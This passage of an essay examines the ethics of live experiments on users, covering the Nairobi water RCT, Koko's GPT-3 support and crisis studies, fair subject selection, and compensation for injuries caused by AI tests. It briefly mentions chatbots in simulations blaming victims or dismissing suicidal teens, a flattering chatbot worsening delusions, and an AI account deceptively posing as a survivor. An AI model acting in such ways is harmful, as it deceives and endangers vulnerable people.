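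One of the two ethics boards that reviewed the study withheld approval in July 2018 and asked whether taking part would make disconnection more likely, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *IRB Statement on Nairobi Water* (2020). The researchers answered in writing that it would not, and the board approved the study within days, apparently relying on their word.

Kenyan observers disagreed about who was responsible. Kwame Owino, who runs a think tank, told Green that a Kenyan utility had chosen these methods and asked for the test, so people should not blame the researchers. Kawango Agot, who directs a research organization, thought it was unethical to run such a study on such a poor population. The forum post *Development RCTs are good actually* defends such experiments and calls the usual way of thinking about them "profoundly weird", much as Meyer had argued about A/B tests.

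In *Enforcing Payment for Water Services*, MacKay argues that it is not enough for researchers to leave people no worse off than under the existing policy. If that policy is unjust, this standard would allow researchers to impose the same injustice in an experiment. He would compare the treatment with the best proven policy that the government could afford and sustain. He leaves open whether the Nairobi experiment met this test, because free water for everyone might not have been sustainable.

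The lottery was reasonably fair to landlords with similar debts, but it did not make it fair for tenants to carry the penalty. About a third of the compounds that qualified had no paying tenants. The utility could have started with those, so that the risk fell on landlords who had signed the contract and on their households. But it would then have learned less about compounds with tenants. MacKay and Saylor describe this conflict between burden sharing and inclusion.

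### Koko's experiments on people in distress

Koko is a nonprofit online service where people ask strangers for emotional support and offer it to others. In October 2022 it let people draft replies with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Gizmodo reported that they could edit, send or reject each draft.

Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced the results on Twitter in January 2023. He wrote that Koko had provided mental health support to about 4,000 people. The test covered about 30,000 messages. People rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and response times fell by half. These ratings show that people liked the messages, but not whether they felt better the next day.

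What the recipients knew is disputed. Morris told Gizmodo that Koko had explained the feature when people joined and had labeled each AI-assisted message "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". But he had also said that people stopped rating the messages highly once they learned a machine had helped write them, which is hard to reconcile with a label on every message. He called the controversy a misunderstanding, and New Scientist updated *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) after he clarified some details.

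Even by Morris's account, the helper had more control than the person in distress. The helper decided whether to use a draft, while the recipient learned about it from a label on the finished message. The psychiatrist John Torous thought Koko had not properly informed such a vulnerable group. According to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, Morris said that users had known and consented, but also that Koko needed neither their knowledge nor their consent because they had accepted the standard user agreement. Facebook had made much the same argument about its own user agreement, but the argument is weaker for people who came to Koko because they were struggling.

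#### The crisis study

Koko had run another experiment a few weeks earlier, in August and September 2022, on people who might have been suicidal. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Software looked for words linked to crisis in posts on platforms such as Tumblr and Discord, and sent the people who used them to Koko. These users saw a privacy policy and terms of service that allowed Koko to use their data for research. A chatbot then asked what they were struggling with.

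Koko randomly assigned users who seemed at risk to two groups. The control group got the number of a crisis hotline. The other group did an activity meant to take about a minute, in which they identified what had upset them, chose ways to cope and made a safety plan that included how to reach a hotline.

The study included 374 people aged 18 to 25. Those who did the activity reported a larger drop in hopelessness ten minutes later, and were more than twice as likely to say they had used the resources they received. The results are promising, but they are self-reported and do not show whether the activity prevented any self-harm.

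Stony Brook University's review board decided this was not research on human subjects, because the university's team had only analyzed data without names. Morris argued that asking for separate consent would have driven away many people in crisis and kept them from getting help. He also pointed out that social media companies usually do very little for such users.

The worry about driving people away is reasonable, since a long form is a serious obstacle for someone in crisis. But Koko could have shown everyone the hotline number first and then asked, in a sentence or two, whether they wanted to help test something new. Anyone who refused would still have had the number. Koko would have enrolled fewer people, and those who agreed might have been calmer than those who refused, which would have made the results less representative.

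Koko's study treated its control group fairly well, because it gave them a hotline number, which is what social media platforms normally offer someone in crisis. Nobody in that group lost something they already had, as the tenants in Nairobi did.

### Staff, free users and repeat subjects

Nobody appears to have worked out a theory of fair selection for AI services, but the same principles apply when these companies choose whom to test on. Their own staff are an obvious first choice. Employees benefit if the product succeeds, understand it better than most users, and can report a problem to the person who can fix it. Some may fear that refusing would hurt their careers, so their managers should not know who has volunteered.

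Staff tests are too small to find rare harm. If a change seriously hurts 1 user in 10,000, a test on 5,000 employees has only a 39 percent chance of including at least one case. Employees are also mostly healthy working adults. Staff tests are useful for catching obvious faults if the company listens to the testers, which OpenAI did not do before its April 2025 update.

A company should test on both free users and subscribers. Testing only on free users would be a fair exchange for free service if the company stated this clearly and people could easily afford a subscription, but many use the free version because they cannot. Testing only on them would make poorer users carry the risk so that richer ones could have a finished product. It would also produce worse evidence if subscribers use the service differently. Nor should the company give a promising safeguard to subscribers first just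 because they pay.

Testing repeatedly on the same people concentrates the risk. Suppose a company runs 20 tests a year, each on 1 percent of its users, and each test seriously harms 1 participant in 10,000. If the company uses the same people every time, each of them has about a 1 in 500 chance of serious harm over the year, and everyone else has none. If it draws a new random sample for each test, every user's risk is about 1 in 50,000. The expected number of people harmed is the same either way, but reusing the same participants exposes them to a hundred times the average risk.

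A limit on the risk of each test would not prevent this, so the company also needs to limit each person's total risk over the year. It should select users for tests by account rather than by conversation. If it picks conversations at random, someone who talks to a chatbot ten times a day is 70 times as likely to come up as someone who uses it once a week, and heavy users include some of the people most likely to be hurt.

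### Control groups without a safeguard

Koko had helped run a much larger experiment before 2022. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested a short exercise meant to encourage Koko users in crisis to use the crisis services the app recommended. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Brief Online Help Seeking Barrier Reduction Intervention*, lists 39,450 participants and a control group that did not get the exercise. If the two groups were equal in size, nearly 20,000 people in crisis went without it.

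Withholding the exercise from the control group was not as bad as it sounds. Nobody knew before the trial whether the exercise worked, so its designers could reasonably claim equipoise. The control group was also no worse off than people outside the trial, who did not get the exercise either. If a safeguard turns out to work, all the users who had to wait for it have the same complaint, whether or not they were in the control group. They care about how long the test delays the general release.

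A company can reduce the number of people who go without a safeguard by making the control group smaller than the group that gets it. The uncertainty in a comparison depends on 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. Suppose a test with two equal groups needs 50,000 users in each. If the company instead gives the safeguard to nearly all of its hundreds of millions of users from the start, it can get about the same precision from a control group of 25,000.

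This arrangement is fair only if the company already has good evidence that the safeguard is safe, because a fault would reach almost everyone. With weaker evidence, a staged rollout is safer. In either case, the company should decide before the test how strong the evidence must be to end it, and give the control group the safeguard as soon as the evidence is that strong. It should not extend the test just to measure the benefit more precisely.

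### Leaving out vulnerable users

MacKay (2016), in *Fair subject selection in clinical research*, rejects the idea that researchers should exclude people simply because they are more susceptible to harm. Excluding children and people with mental illness from a test seems careful, and medical researchers long excluded pregnant women for similar reasons. MacKay and Saylor cite critics who consider excluding pregnant women unjust, because these women still need treatment and their doctors have less evidence about what is safe.

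Teenagers are in a similar position with chatbots. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, told a US Senate committee that children use chatbots "right now, at massive scale" (Torney, 2025). If a company excludes teenagers from a test and then gives them the finished product, they are still exposed to it, but in a general release instead of a small, closely watched trial. Exclusion protects them only if the company also withholds the new version from them until it has evidence about how they respond.

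Some of that evidence can come from simulations, which can reveal failures without exposing real teenagers to them. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes simulated conversations in which chatbots blamed a victim or answered suicidal thoughts with "I have no interest in your life".

To learn how real teenagers respond over months, a company could run a separate study with the consent of the teenagers and their parents, with clinicians watching and a low limit on risk. MacKay and Saylor allow for this, because a set of studies can satisfy fair inclusion even if each study leaves some people out. But requiring parents' permission could exclude teenagers who hide their problems at home, and they may be the ones who rely on the chatbot most.

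Adults with depression or psychosis can often decide for themselves whether to take part in a test, and a diagnosis alone is a poor reason to exclude them. But someone in an acute crisis may not be able to weigh the risks. A company could ask users while they are well whether it may include them in tests of crisis safeguards, and let them change their minds at any time. This would still miss people who never expected to need those safeguards.

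## Paying people for the risk and the harm

Even if a company chooses its test users fairly, some of them may be harmed so that others can have a safer product. The company can partly make up for this by paying everyone who takes part, compensating anyone the test injures, or refunding customers who got worse service than they paid for.

Medical researchers already combine the first two payments. Imperial College London's *Purpose of COVID-19 human challenge studies* describes a study that deliberately infected healthy young adults with the virus. Volunteers could earn up to £4,470 for their time and inconvenience. Anyone who developed long COVID would get compensation for lost earnings, and insurance covered more serious consequences.

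### Whether a fee can be too high

The usual worry about fees is "undue inducement", a payment so attractive that it undermines a person's consent. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, examine three forms of it. First, a large payment might make people overlook the risks, though experiments suggest that it does not and may even make them more careful. Second, it might tempt people to hide an illness that should keep them out of a trial. This does happen, but some research suggests that larger payments do not make it more common. Third, it might be so hard to turn down that people join against their own wishes, as when someone distrusts the researchers but needs the money.

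Al and colleagues think this last danger is a good reason to keep incentives small. They define an incentive as money paid only to persuade people to join, on top of expenses and compensation for time and burdens. They suggest a limit of €100 until there is better evidence. They also fear that large incentives would shift more of the burden of research onto poor people, who already make up most professional trial volunteers.

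Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Payment in challenge studies*, worry more about paying too little. They write about infection trials like Imperial's, many of which test vaccines. They argue that an offer of money cannot coerce anyone, because it adds an option without removing any. If a review board has found the risks reasonable, they see joining for a large sum as no less reasonable than joining for nothing. But they think researchers who pay too little for a real risk exploit their volunteers. They would pay a basic hourly wage plus extra for pain and risk. *Compensation for cures* compares these volunteers to coal miners and skyscraper builders, whose wages reflect the dangers of the work.

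Actual payments follow no clear principle. Experts told Grimwade and colleagues about 25 infection studies, which paid between nothing and £3,393. Of two studies of the same pathogen, both in poorer countries, one paid £15.36 a day and the other £38.50.

Members of the public mostly favor paying for risk. In the same research, 92 percent of 264 British respondents agreed that payment should reflect risk and that anyone harmed should get more, compared with 28 percent of 36 experts. *An Ethical Analysis of Public Attitudes towards Controlled Human Infection Studies* reports that 67 percent of 612 respondents in Singapore supported a basic wage with extra for risk. These surveys don't settle the ethical question. Of the British respondents, 72 percent also thought that large payments could impair people's judgment.

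Al and colleagues answer that a small incentive exploits no one, because nobody has a claim to an incentive and exploitation is a concern about compensation for burdens. The disagreement is smaller than it first seems, because if bearing a risk is a burden, then paying for it is compensation and the €100 limit does not apply. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in *Should practice and policy be revised to allow for risk-proportional payment*, note that paying for risk would depart from most guidelines but might change payments only slightly in the kinds of study that boards now approve.

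For many chatbot tests, the payments for risk would be tiny. Suppose a test gives each user a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury that would take $60,000 to compensate. That risk is worth $6 per user, an amount few people would find hard to refuse. But if the company pays only that fee, the people it injures also get just $6, so a fee for risk cannot replace compensation for injury.

### People who do not know they are in a test

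A fee can make participation fair only if people are free to refuse the offer. Facebook's users in 2012 and the members of r/changemyview were never asked to take part, so no fee could have made their participation fair. A company could credit users' accounts when it tells them about a test afterwards. That would be a decent gesture, but the users would still have had no chance to decide whether the money was worth the risk.

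Free service does not count as payment for being tested, because users get it whether or not they are in a test. A discount for users who agree to tests would count as payment.

Fees are even less use to bystanders, who can only receive something afterwards because the company rarely knows beforehand who they will be.

### Refunds for worse service

Refunds are the simplest of the three payments because nobody has to prove an injury. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and spends three days on a version that turns out to be worse, the refund would be $2. The company knows which accounts had that version, so it can pay them all automatically when the test ends.

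The control group would get no compensation if the new version proved better, since its members received the service they had bought. The ChatGPT subscribers whose messages OpenAI sent to a model they had not chosen had a better claim. OpenAI could argue that the other model was safer, but the subscribers had paid partly to be able to choose their model.

Free users have no payment to get back, and a $2 refund does not help a subscriber who lost a day's work. A company should therefore not make customers give up other claims to get a refund. Paying some outsiders would be as simple as refunding a customer. If Claude took data that normally required a fee, Anthropic could pay the fee.

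### Three routes to compensation for injury

An injured person can sue, but she usually has to show that the company was at fault and that its fault caused her injury. She may have to spend a lot of money before she knows whether she will win. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reported that courts had refused to apply Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, to chatbots, which removes one obstacle for plaintiffs. But Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court records published on an app company's website, found that by October 25 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Character.AI, which makes AI companions, settled several cases and then went bankrupt. People with later claims against a bankrupt company may have to compete with its other creditors.

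Medical research offers a second route, no-fault compensation, in which the injured person does not need to prove negligence. *A python's embrace?* (Winters, 2026) traces formal proposals for it to the early 1970s, when some lawyers and doctors argued that protecting research subjects was a normal cost of research. The Belmont Report did not recommend any such scheme, but the Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of medical research ethics, has called since 2013 for treatment and compensation for people harmed by research. EU law requires every member state to have a compensation system for injuries in clinical trials.

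The United States has no such general requirement. According to the *Research Participant Bill of Rights*, researchers only have to tell volunteers whether care or compensation will be available. Surveys that ended in 2012 found that more than half of American research institutions offered no compensation, and according to the article, there is little sign of change since. The University of Washington is an exception. Winters reports that it has run its own no-fault fund since 1979, which provides free care at the university and covers up to about $10,000 of other costs. Participants must give up the right to sue before they can claim.

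Some countries' compensation schemes for research injuries exclude psychological injury, the harm that a chatbot is most likely to cause. *Disparate compensation policies for research related injury*, which compares the rules in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, lists this exclusion for Russia and South Africa. A scheme copied from either country would not compensate a user whose delusion a flattering chatbot had made worse.

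The third route is a public fund. In 1986 Congress created one for people injured by routine vaccines, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains. It doesn't cover experimental vaccines. Congress feared that lawsuits would drive manufacturers out of the market and cause shortages, so an injured person must generally go to the program before suing. Anyone who accepts its award gives up the right to sue the manufacturer. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. The tax is $0.75 for each disease the dose prevents, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration (2025), which runs the program, so a combined vaccine against three diseases is taxed $2.25.

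The program has paid about $5.6 billion since 1988, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). For recent vaccines, it has compensated about one person per million doses. Lawyers received about 11 percent of the total, while lawyers and administrators received a third of the Hawthorn settlement. But a claim takes two to three years on average, and the program has dismissed about as many claims as it has paid.

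A fund can also be much less generous. Claims over COVID-19 vaccines go to a separate federal program for emergency treatments. By June 1, 2026, it had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 of them, less than 2 percent, eligible for payment, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Many of the rejected claims may have been weak, but such a low success rate shows that a fund can offer little to people who need its help.

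### Proving that a test caused the harm

All of these routes still require showing that the test caused the injury. This is the main obstacle to compensating users of AI services, because distress, delusions and suicidal thoughts are common among people who have never been in a test.

If a change raises the rate of mental-health crises from 10 to 11 per 10,000 users, as in the earlier example, it causes one in every 11 crises in the test group, so the chance that it caused any particular person's crisis is only about 9 percent.

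American civil courts usually require a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, meaning a chance above 50 percent. A plaintiff with only statistical evidence could not win unless the change more than doubled the rate of crises. If 2.3 million users got the change, it would cause 230 crises, and the company might owe nothing for any of them.

Evidence about the individual can strengthen a person's claim, and the company holds most of it. The company should record which version each account had and when, and keep that record for as long as people can bring claims. Conversations can also be evidence. If a chatbot told a man to stop taking his medication and he stopped the next day, his case is far stronger than the average for his group. But keeping millions of intimate conversations for years would be a serious privacy risk, so the company could let users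 save their own copies instead.

Users can ask for these records only if they know about the test, so the company should tell them which version they had. Knowing this may lead some people to blame the test for an illness they would have had anyway, but it may also lead someone to recognize a problem early and get help.

When it is unclear whether a vaccine caused an injury, the vaccine program relies on a presumption. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If a claimant's injury is on the table and appeared in time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. People with other injuries must present a medical theory, show a logical sequence of cause and effect, and show that the timing fits. Even so, about 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine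 was responsible.

An independent board could write a similar table before an AI test. For a change that might encourage delusions, the table could list a hospital admission for psychosis within two weeks of receiving the new version. The choice of entries would cause disputes. In 2017 the US health secretary added shoulder injuries from vaccination to the vaccine table. In January 2021 the health department issued a rule removing them, but it later rescinded the rule.

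A company can also pay by group, dividing compensation for the harm among everyone who might have suffered it. The table applies each rule to the 2.3 million users, of whom 2,530 have a crisis, assuming each crisis is valued at $60,000.

| Rule | People paid | Payment to each | Total | Cost per exposed user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause must be more likely than not | None, on statistics alone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
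| Presumption of cause | 2,530 | $60,000 | $151.8 million | $66 |
| Payment in proportion to the chance of cause | 2,530 | About $5,450 | $13.8 million | $6 |

Proportional payment charges the company for exactly the harm it did, but it badly underpays the 230 people whom the change hurt and gives money to 2,300 others who would have been hurt anyway. A presumption pays all 2,530 people in full, so the company pays for 11 times the harm it did. A presumption works better for injuries that are rare without the change, because few of the people it pays would have been hurt anyway.

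When nobody can identify the victims, money can go to a common purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026) proposes using settlements with technology companies this way. Such settlements can be large, and Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reported that Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. A fund for the members of r/changemyview could have paid for moderation tools, but it would have been little comfort to someone who had confided in an AI account posing as a survivor.

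Users in a control group have no special claim to compensation while it is uncertain whether the new safeguard works. But if the company continues the test after the evidence has met the company's own standard for stopping, it should pay for the harm that follows.

### What compensation would cost

The earlier exposure calculation used the example of a test on 30,000 users that seriously harms three of them. If the company pays each harmed user $60,000, close to what each child received after the Hawthorn drill, the cost is $180,000, or $6 per exposed user.

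The cost per user depends heavily on the size of the award. The vaccine program's awards have averaged about $378,000, which would bring the cost to $38 per user. If each injury cost $8 million, the low end of press reports about Cruise's settlement with the woman its car dragged, the cost would be $800 per user. If a company can't afford this, that is a reason to reconsider running the test.

Most harm may also go unreported. If only one injured person in ten comes forward, the company pays $18,000 on average, or 60 cents per exposed user, and the other injured people bear the remaining $162,000. The company then has too little reason to make the test safer and would save money by not looking for victims.

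Making the company pay ten times as much for each reported injury would correct its incentives. But people who stayed silent would still get nothing, and awards of $600,000 would attract false claims. Finding more of the injured would be better. The company could send every participant a short questionnaire after the test, and an independent body could read the answers and decide the claims. Any money set aside for injuries that nobody reports could pay for crisis services.

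### Whether a duty to pay would discourage testing

If a company has to pay for the harm its tests cause, it has a reason to use archived data or a simulation before testing on live users, to keep the live test small and to stop it early. It may also drop a test whose only aim is to make a chatbot slightly more entertaining.

But requiring companies to pay only for harm from tests would do damage, because a company could avoid paying by launching the change to everyone without testing it. In the earlier example, an untested launch to 500 million users would harm 50,000 people. If the company owes them nothing, skipping the test saves it $180,000. If it must pay for harm from launches too, the untested launch costs it $3 billion. Testing on 30,000 users first would cut the expected total to about $150 million, nearly all of it from the 5 percent chance that the test misses the fault. With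 108,000 test users, the expected total would be about $700,000, so the company would have a strong financial reason to run the larger test.

Even an equal duty to compensate users would fall harder on careful companies. A randomized test produces good evidence of how much harm a change does, and injured users can use that evidence in court. A company that releases a change to everyone at once produces much less evidence. Courts or lawmakers could correct this by presuming that a risky change caused the harm if the company could feasibly have tested it before launch but didn't.

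Arranging compensation can delay useful work, as it has in medical research. Winters studied COPCOV, a trial of whether cheap antimalarial drugs could prevent COVID-19, which recruited 4,652 people in 11 countries. The extra insurance it needed cost more than £110,000, or about £24 per participant, and delayed approval by up to nine months in some countries. Partly because of insurance, only two countries were recruiting when vaccines arrived in early 2021. These problems came more from buying separate policies to satisfy different countries than from paying injured people. A standing fund that covers all of a company's tests would avoid much of this.

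Lawmakers could also copy the vaccine program's bargain, giving a company some protection from lawsuits over its tests if it registered them, told users about them and paid into a no-fault fund. The EU's sandboxes offer less protection, since a company there avoids fines but stays liable for damage. Protection from lawsuits could make companies careless. To discourage this, the fund should charge more to companies whose tests hurt more people, unlike the vaccine tax, which is the same however safe the product is.

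### What was on offer in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have announced a standing scheme to compensate users or bystanders injured by its live tests. Companies have paid some volunteers, as in OpenAI's trial with MIT, and have settled some lawsuits. No country appears to have a no-fault compensation law for AI tests. Florida's attorney general has proposed making technology companies pay fines and compensate victims when their chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. That proposal would not cover a test that caused distress but involved no crime.

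Insurers have been moving away from covering AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that AI exclusions were spreading through businesses' general and professional liability policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that other policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for government action to build a proper market for AI insurance.

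*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the company had warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. Its insurance also did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But a company that can pay such a settlement doesn't need an insurer to compensate three people in a test of 30,000. It could set aside the $180,000 before the test begins, much as the University of Washington pays for research injuries from its own fund. A small developer might be unable to do this, and without insurance or a shared fund, its users' compensation would depend on the developer staying in business.
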